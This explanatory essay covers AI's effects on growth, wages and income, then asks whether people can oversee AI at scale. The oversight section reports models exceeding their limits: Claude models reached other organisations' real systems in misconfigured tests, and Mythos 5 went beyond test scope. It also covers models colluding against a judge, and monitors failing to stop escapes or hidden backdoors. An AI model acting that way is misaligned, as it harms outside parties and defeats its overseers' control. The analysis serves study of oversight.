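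*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to these bottlenecks. Both sides still expect explosive growth if AI can eventually do everything. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. The history of automation supports this view, since people still had to do the tasks that computers couldn't, even as computers became vastly cheaper. But that history is a weaker guide to a technology that could learn most tasks at about the same time.

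### When AI improves AI

AI systems can also do some of the research that improves AI, such as writing better software or designing better chips. This creates a feedback loop in which better AI makes research more productive and the research produces better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that neither step is guaranteed. A model may improve at tasks that weren't slowing research down, and more research may not produce a better model.

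Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. How long the next doubling takes depends on how much harder it is:

time for the next doubling = research needed ÷ number of AI researchers

If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, twice as many researchers finish it in three quarters of the time, and the loop speeds up. If the first doubling took a year, all later ones would fit into the following three years, so some physical limit must eventually stop them. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research, the doublings take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on, and the loop slows down.

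The estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply that each doubling of productivity in the American economy takes almost nine times as much research as the one before. A loop with that ratio would fade quickly. Software may be much easier to improve than a whole economy, but that doesn't establish whether the loop could sustain itself once AI also generates the income that pays for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating the condition for a self-sustaining loop to future work.

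Jones and Tonetti work out a similar condition for their own model. When output rises by 1 percent, the extra income pays for more machines and research, which eventually raise output by a further percentage that they call Φ (phi). If Φ is below 1, each round of gains is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 for American business as a whole, just below that threshold, and about 2 for the computer industry. With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth would be 19 percent a year, but the economy would take a very long time to reach it.

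AI research has its own bottleneck tasks. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a better chip design is useless until a factory has made the chips, so AI improves more slowly through hardware than through software. If running experiments on a fixed number of chips made up half of AI research, then by the same formula as before, unlimited AI researchers would only double the pace at an elasticity of 0.5. People can be a bottleneck too. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code already limits how fast Anthropic can work.

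In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. A century of growth at 2 percent a year multiplies incomes by about seven, so fitting it into ten years would take growth of 22 percent a year. Output would probably lag behind the discoveries, because people would still have to test new medicines and build new power plants.

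### Is AI research already speeding up?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people might rate the work differently.

If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 35 percent faster. If the researchers it freed could all move to the remaining work, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be about 83 percent. Both figures fit Anthropic's assessment from that August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

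Google DeepMind found less evidence of a speed-up. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

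In November, The News International reported on an interview that gave a different impression. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in it that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers because it uses a measured trend. But Google has released newer models since then, and AI may have contributed more to those.

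Both companies' figures suggest that writing code was not the main limit on the speed of AI research. AI took over most of the coding at both companies, but neither reported that its research had become several times faster.

### Measured effects so far

Economists mostly forecast that AI will add little to growth over the next decade or so. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year from researchers at the OECD and 0.29 points from those at the European Central Bank. It also lists Epoch AI's estimate of 30 points. Jones and Tonetti cite a forecast by Daron Acemoglu of less than 0.1 points a year, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that raises it to 0.7.

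Measured effects in 2026 are closer to the smaller forecasts. A quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing companies, according to US Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. If AI made these businesses 10 percent more productive, and they produced a quarter of the country's output, total output would rise by 2.5 percent. Spread over five years, that would add about half a percentage point to annual growth.

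Profits show even less change. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Companies may still be learning to use the technology, as they did with electricity, which took decades to transform factories. Because of competition, they may also pass some of the benefit on to customers as lower prices rather than keep it as profit.

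AI has a more immediate effect on output through construction. Spending on AI chips and data centers is almost 1 percent of world output, and it counts as output when companies build them, whether or not the chips later prove useful. In growth figures for the next few years, a building boom could therefore look like the start of an AI-driven acceleration.

The measurements so far don't rule out much faster growth later, but some forecasts can soon be tested. GATE's standard settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027. Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on the computer industry has growth above 4 percent from the start and above 6 percent by 2030, so a few more years near 2 percent would be strong evidence against it. Their simulation based on American business as a whole will be much harder to test, since incomes in it barely differ from the old trend for decades.

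## What would happen to wages, and who would receive the income?

A larger economy does not guarantee higher pay. *We Won't be Missed*, a 2025 paper by the Yale University economist Restrepo, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. In this model, nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them with computation. If that cost depends on how much computation a brain does, estimates for the brain would help predict the limit on wages.

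### The ceiling on pay

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but which doesn't have to expand for growth to continue. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Despite the name, AI can eventually do all of it in this model. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, design and even academic economics.

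Companies eventually use AI for all the essential work. Economists often argue that people can specialise in whatever they do relatively well and leave the rest to machines. But if only people did some essential task, their limited numbers would hold back growth while AI's output of everything else kept rising, so companies would add AI to that task as well. From then on, an hour of human work is worth the computation it saves:

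highest hourly wage = computation needed to replace one hour of work × price of computation

For someone who can do several tasks, the ceiling depends on the task for which AI needs the most computation.

Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that companies will never automate most human work, but the paper describes this only as a possibility. The wage ceiling would still apply to people who do supplementary work, because companies would replace them if that cost less than their wages.

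### What the ceiling would be at current prices

In October 2026, companies paid about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One H100 at peak speed is enough to replace a worker if that takes 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. The ceiling on the worker's wage is then $2.74 an hour, or about $5,500 for a year of 2,000 hours.

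| FLOP/s needed to replace one worker | H100s | Hourly ceiling at current rents | Hourly ceiling if rents fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $0.03 | $0.003 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 | $0.27 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27.40 | $2.74 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $274 | $27.40 |

If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year and rents fall to match, rents will take almost nine years to fall tenfold. The ceiling would fall to the wage of someone who earns $40 an hour, and whose replacement needs 10^17 FLOP/s, after about seven years. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, every ceiling in the table would be three times as high. Replacing physical work would also require paying for robots.

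Today's AI agents already cost about as much as those in the middle rows of the table. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a B300 rental price of $10.85 an hour in late November. A GB300, which uses the same silicon, can run one or two copies of Fable 5, so the chips for each copy cost roughly $5 to $11 an hour. These agents cannot yet do most whole jobs, and the ceiling doesn't apply to work that no AI can do, however cheap chips become.

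The table is not a forecast of future pay. If an H100 could do a $40-an-hour job, companies would bid its rent up towards $40, and the rent would fall only as chipmakers built more chips. Demand for AI has already pushed rents up on a smaller scale. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

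If AI could do any job for $2.74 an hour, most goods and services would become much cheaper, so a wage of $2.74 would buy far more than it does now. In Restrepo's model, the purchasing power of the wage ceiling eventually stops falling, because each additional chip adds as much to output as the one before.

### Why labour's share would shrink

The ceiling limits what each worker can earn, but computing power keeps growing, so more and more of the income goes to the owners of chips. Once AI does all the essential work, the labour share can be at most:

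computation needed to replace all workers ÷ (computation needed to replace all workers + AI computing power)

Suppose replacing each of the world's 3.6 billion workers takes one brain-equivalent.

| AI computing power | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| Parity with humanity | 31% |
| Ten times parity | 4% |
| A hundred times parity | 0.4% |

These percentages are the same for every brain estimate. A higher estimate raises both the computation needed to replace workers and the computing power needed for parity by the same factor, so it changes only the dates. Workers in rich countries now receive about 60 percent of national income, so by parity their share would have fallen by at least half. The limit doesn't apply if AI reaches parity before it can do the essential work.

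Physical work could delay the decline. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers essential physical tasks that people find easy but that take machines an enormous amount of computation. People would keep doing those tasks, and earning a share of income, until computing power was abundant enough. The paper presents this as a change to Restrepo's assumptions, but Restrepo already allows the cost of automation to differ between tasks. The paper's contribution is a reason to expect a long transition.

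*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that people would still have to check AI's work. If unchecked work can do hidden damage and only people can check it, checking is essential work that AI cannot take over. In that case, Restrepo's result would not hold, and people who could do the checking would remain scarce and valuable.

### Can pay still rise?

Workers can receive a smaller share of income and still earn more, if total income grows fast enough. In one version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, which makes both chips and people more productive. The formulas imply that, in the long run:

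growth of wages = growth of computing power ÷ β

growth of output = growth of wages + growth of computing power

β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A β of 3, close to the American estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, means that each doubling of productivity takes eight times as much research as the one before. At that value, if computing power grew by 15 percent a year, wages would grow by 5 percent a year and output by 20 percent. Wages would double every 14 years, and labour's share of income would halve about every five years.

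Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, even without faster research. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what workers produced before AI. Their move would raise total output if they produced more there than they earn outside. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it.

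The argument is about workers as a group, so some could still lose. It also assumes that people in the zone need only their own skills. They would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects AI to increase the supply of both.

How much individual workers lose also depends on whether chips or software limits automation. If chips are scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful but software is the obstacle, each breakthrough can transform an occupation at once. Workers whose skills are still needed may earn very high wages until AI can do the last of their tasks, when their pay suddenly drops to the ceiling.

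In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They point to evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They doubt that computing power will grow as easily as Restrepo assumes, because chip improvements have slowed and components are approaching their minimum size. They also argue that some tasks may need so much computation that AGI arrives much later. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI system then scored 16 percent, compared with 62 percent for people. That example is now out of date, since GPT-6 Astra gets nearly everything right on the test's successor.

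### Four scenarios for wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over the least demanding tasks first. In their model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. Building more machines also raises wages, because it makes workers scarcer relative to machines. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how quickly tasks are automated compared with how quickly investment adds machines.

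In one example, the economy's machines can do ten times as much work as its people. Wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent as automation continues. Wages can therefore rise for a long time and then collapse with little warning.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Grow by about 2 percent a year, along with output |
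| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, a collapse would leave wages at a little over a third of their initial level, while output would grow by 18 percent a year once automation was complete. In the last scenario, wages recover because some tasks still need people, and investment eventually provides enough machines to make workers scarce again.

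Korinek and Suh's results are largely consistent with Restrepo's, although they look more pessimistic. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation are the same as they would be with no automation at all. Today's workers earn more than that because they have machines to work with and production still requires workers. Full automation would remove that advantage, so workers could end up much worse off than now, though no worse off than they would be without machines.

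Two extensions change the outlook in opposite directions. If AI also speeds up research, wages can start rising again after a collapse. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of that resource, wages peak after about ten years.

### Work that people want other people to do

All these results could change if customers insist on human workers. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people want to watch humans struggle and achieve. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, that society might reserve for people even after machines could do them. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs.

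*AI and the Human Condition*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, predicts that people will value art and podcasts more because other people made them. It also notes that farming fell from 81 percent of the American workforce in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later, while new kinds of work appeared. But those new jobs needed abilities that machines still lacked, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in an economy where machines can do everything.

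Labour's share of total income would depend on how much people spent on human work. If they always spent 20 percent of their income on it, labour's share could never fall below 20 percent. A tenfold rise in output would then more than triple total pay, from 60 percent of today's output to at least 200 percent. If people instead spent a fixed sum on human work, labour's share would shrink towards zero as the economy grew.

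Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. People who would otherwise prefer a human therapist might choose an AI that was as good as the best in the world, had detailed knowledge of each patient and was always available. The argument seems plausible for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but much less so for sport. Sport wouldn't employ everyone, though, because millions of fans can watch the same few athletes.

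### Who would own the machines?

People can also receive income from AI by owning part of it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider how unequal that income would be. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because tools needed workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If robots didn't need workers, accumulating capital would no longer reduce inequality in this way.

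The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public stock held by households, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American income before redistribution and probably well over 0.9 for stock ownership. If nearly all income came from stocks, incomes would be about as unequal as stock ownership is now. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

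Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year and two families start with equal fortunes. If one reinvests 90 percent of its income, it grows 18 percent richer each year, while the other reinvests half and grows 10 percent richer. After 30 years, the first family is about eight times as rich as the second. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported equipment with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel add that wages could still be very high in absolute terms.

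Albrecht accepts in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income could rise, but doubts that it would approach 100 percent. Capital can keep accumulating without limit only if its returns always cover both its loss of value and the reward that savers demand. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, capital must earn 33 percent a year forever. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with 20 or 30 percent of income still going to workers. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme outcome, but even a labour share of 30 percent would be half of today's.

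In Restrepo's model, a worker whom a machine could replace perfectly still saves an employer the cost of using a machine instead. Albrecht's other claim, that labour would be worthless if machines could replace it perfectly, therefore doesn't follow.

Stratechery questions whether ownership would matter if AI could satisfy everyone's material needs, and whether today's property laws would survive. But even if AI could make enough for everyone, not everyone would necessarily receive it. AI would still need chips, land and energy, and people with no claim on these would depend on what the owners or governments chose to give them.

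### Taxes, public ownership and payments

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Albrecht objects that workers would pay for it. If savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax, and returns are taxed at 50 percent, investments must earn 10 percent before tax. Fewer projects would earn that much, so companies would build fewer machines and workers would become less productive. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

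Albrecht's objection is strongest while most people live on wages that depend on having machines to work with. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages no longer depend on the number of machines once machines can do everything. A tax on capital would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Land and natural resources cannot be moved abroad, but they account for only about 5 percent of world income. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but ownership would still become more concentrated. Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other capital taxes, because about half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live to spend. But they apply only once a generation, and a fortune growing 18 percent a year would multiply more than a hundredfold in 30 years.

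A tax on computing power would also raise the upper limit on wages. A 50 percent tax would increase the price of renting an H100 from $2.74 to $4.11 an hour if customers paid the whole tax. The main difficulty is that companies could build their data centers in countries without the tax. The tax would also make AI more expensive for medical research and other work that benefits everyone.

A government could instead limit automation directly. Korinek and Suh find that this could keep wages growing and would reduce output only slightly at first, but that output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

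Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Trammell and Patel also consider state ownership of all capital, perhaps with AI-run companies that still compete. The main objection is that whoever controlled the state would control everyone's income. Smaller public stakes in AI companies would reduce this danger but would also bring in less money.

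Governments could distribute the proceeds of any of these policies as universal payments. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that a small part of the extra output could compensate workers for lost wages. If world output tripled to $360 trillion a year, a tenth of it would provide each person with about $4,400 a year, compared with today's output of about $14,600 per person.

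The main objection to universal payments is that people whose work the economy no longer needed would depend on their government's continued willingness to pay them. Payments also wouldn't replace the sense of being needed that Restrepo thinks work provides. Each government can tax only income within its jurisdiction, so countries without AI companies or data centers would have to rely on the generosity of countries that had them.

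## Could people still supervise AI working on that scale?

Suppose 100 million AI agents each write 50 tokens a second. By Li and Bye's estimate, the hardware expected by the end of 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million agents on the best models. A token is about three quarters of a word, and most adults read about 240 words a minute, or four a second:

words written per second: 100 million × 50 × 0.75 = 3.75 billion

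people reading at any moment: 3.75 billion ÷ 4 ≈ 940 million

full-time readers, at 40 hours a week: 940 million × 4.2 ≈ 3.9 billion

Even if all of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers did nothing but read the AI agents' output, they could not keep up. A million full-time readers could cover only about one word in 3,900.

Reviewers could skip most of this text, because agents write long notes to themselves as they work. If finished work made up 1 percent of the total, 39 million full-time readers could keep up with it. But checking a contract or a program takes much longer than reading it. At a tenth of normal reading speed, keeping up would take 390 million people.

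### Volume, speed and difficulty

More readers would help with the volume of work but not with its speed. An agent that starts at five on a Friday afternoon will have written 8.6 million words by nine on Monday morning, which would take one person 15 working weeks to read. By that Monday, it may also have sent emails, changed a database and placed orders. A program that checks each action as it happens can keep pace, as banks' computers do when they block suspicious card payments.

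The work may also be too difficult for a reviewer to check, even with unlimited time. Most people couldn't find a mistake in a chip design however slowly they read it. Sampling cuts the amount to read, and automated checks run at the agents' speed, but neither helps a reviewer understand the work. Researchers call methods for weaker supervisors, human or AI, to check the work of stronger AI systems "scalable oversight".

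### Random audits

The simplest response to volume is to check a random sample. The chance that an audit catches a fault at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share audited × chance of recognising the fault)^(number of times it occurs)

The table uses the million readers' share, one in 3,900, and treats each fault as a separate piece of work.

| Times the fault occurs | Chance of catching it if reviewers recognise it every time | If they recognise it one time in ten |
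|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 23% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 92% |

Random audits are good at catching common faults but often miss rare ones. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 10,000 randomly chosen tasks, they can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Among a billion tasks, there could still be up to about 300,000 faults.

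AI has one advantage over human staff in that copies of a model share the same weights. A developer who finds a fault in one copy can therefore try to train it out of all of them. But retraining would not undo any serious damage the fault had already done.

### Limits on what agents may do without approval

Employers can require agents to ask permission before they do anything hard to undo, such as paying a supplier or deleting records. If each of the 100 million agents asked once an hour, and a person took one minute to decide, about 1.7 million people would have to be on duty at all times. Covering every shift would take about 7 million full-time employees, which is a lot but not impossible.

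The weak point is that an approver can learn little in a minute. They can read 240 words in that time, but the agent has written 135,000 since its last request. In practice, the approver would have to rely on the agent's own summary. Someone who decides 480 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, may also stop reading them carefully. Allowing ten minutes for each request would raise the number of employees to 70 million.

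Limits also fail when people set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

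The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a related problem in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows such access by default. All these tests ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so they don't measure how often such incidents occur in ordinary use. But they show that telling a model where its task ends is a much weaker limit than making it technically unable to go further.

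### AI systems that review other AI systems

When there is too much for people to read, AI can do the reading. In July 2026, Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for the testing group METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

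Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 770 working years to do the same review.

No human team could have done this review in a few weeks, so AI clearly helps with volume. It is less certain how much AI helps with detection, because finding four known cases again is a small test, and the reviewer might have missed unknown ones. The July search had failed simply because it left out some of the relevant transcripts.

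Automated checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons.

### Why a model may miss its own mistakes

Adding AI reviewers helps little if they make the same errors as the AI whose work they check, as copies of one model often do. If an AI applies a tax rule incorrectly because its training data misstated it, a reviewer trained on the same data will probably approve the result.

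Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 percent of its tasks, and each reviewer normally misses a tenth of the mistakes in the work it checks. The middle column applies if the reviewers' misses are unrelated to one another. The last column applies if half of the mistakes come from something the model has learned wrongly, so no copy of it can detect them.

| Reviewers | Tasks with an undetected mistake, unrelated misses | With a shared blind spot |
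|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 1% | 5.5% |
| Two | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Ten | almost none | 5% |

Even a thousand reviewers could not bring the rate below 5 percent if they shared a blind spot. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge had such a blind spot, because both it and the agents were weak at using 3D software.

Using an AI reviewer from a different developer should help, though developers train their models on much of the same text. Giving the reviewer different tools or information may help more. A supervisor can also plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewer finds. But people can only plant mistakes they can recognise, so the count would be weak evidence of how well the reviewer checks work beyond any human expert.

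In a section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. Claude might well notice a gap in the argument, but if its training had given it a harmful tendency that Anthropic's tests missed, Claude's approval would be poor evidence that the tendency wasn't there.

### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different use of AI reviewers in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides which is right. The method relies on flaws often being easier to recognise than to find. If one step in a thousand-step argument is wrong, the opposing model can point to it, and the judge has to check only that step.

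The judge still has to understand the disputed step. Some wrong answers are easier to defend than the right ones because they are simpler or fit what the judge already believes. The method also depends on the models really opposing each other. Two copies of the same model could share a false belief that neither would challenge, or they could cooperate to mislead the judge.

### How well do weaker models oversee stronger ones?

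Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability. They set language models against one another in four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. From the results, they gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use:

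overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

A model with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9 percent chance. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap there means people prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

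| Game | What happens | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

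Debate's 51.7 percent is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher percentage doesn't show that it is the best method. The percentages also come from lines fitted to the results, rather than from games between models exactly 400 points apart.

The trend as models improve is more encouraging. In debates over questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In Mafia and Wargames, greater ability also helped the overseers more than their opponents. The reverse was true in Backdoor Code, where more capable models succeeded more often at planting faults, although only because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid the faults better.

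Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold:

chance for the whole chain = chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at step n

Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first overseer, skill at the game rises at the same rate as general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Their formula then gives a 9 percent chance of success with one step, 25 percent with two and 33 percent with four. Beyond four steps, the chance falls because there are more steps that can fail. Without the overseer's advantage, a single step is best, but it succeeds only 1 percent of the time. A chain is therefore useful mainly for tasks on which checking is easier than deceiving. The success rates in the table assume the best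 number of steps for each game.

These figures don't estimate how often real AI systems escape supervision. The researchers instructed the models to act as opponents, and most models at work are not trying to defeat anyone. The games were simple, with hidden faults that a person would often find obvious, and role-playing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The overseers were also AI models, so the study didn't measure how well people would do. It does suggest that the success of supervision depends heavily on the task, and that nobody should assume a weaker supervisor will succeed. For comparison, American regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year.

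### Work that a machine can check

Formal proofs avoid most of these problems. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes each step precisely enough for a small, well-tested program to confirm that it follows from earlier ones. The program doesn't need to be as capable as the author, and it checks every step no matter how long the proof is. Mathematicians can therefore accept machine-checked results from an AI, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Lance Fortnow described in October 2026, without trusting the AI.

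People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, together with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that deletes the whole list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The request should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The missing requirement is easy to spot in a sorting program, but the full list of requirements for a hospital's records system might run to hundreds of pages.

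Most work has no such list. Nobody knows how to write a formal statement that a drug is safe or a budget is fair. Developers usually check ordinary software with tests, which try only some of the possible inputs. The faults in Backdoor Code were designed to pass such tests. Proofs can still rule out particular dangers, such as a program sending data to an outside address. People can then safely accept part of the work at any volume, but they and AI reviewers still have to judge the rest.

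### Supervision at Anthropic in 2026

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff can comfortably read. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The Decoder reported a figure of eight times for the second quarter, though the two sources may count code differently.

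Infobae's October report on the filing adds that engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times that would be 4,500 lines, which would take 15 hours to review at 300 lines an hour. Engineers must therefore skim the code, check a sample of it, or leave much of the reviewing to AI. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, but reviewers have to deal with the useless code too.

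Supervision also depends on whether Anthropic would know if its models had become dangerous. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

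The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Even so, their reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement, because they relied on the models' limited ability, and that protection disappears as models improve.

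METR had much more access for two assessments in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were no longer much help because the models now scored near the top of them.

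The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals, but outsiders can't check its reasoning. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it remained unsure.

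Some critics doubt that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, that its people are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But METR can still turn up mistakes without the power to stop anything. It has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, and the fourth security incident came to light only because Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR.

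Auditors would need settled methods as well as full independence and access. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on behavioural tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

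## Who would control the computing power, and what could they do with it?

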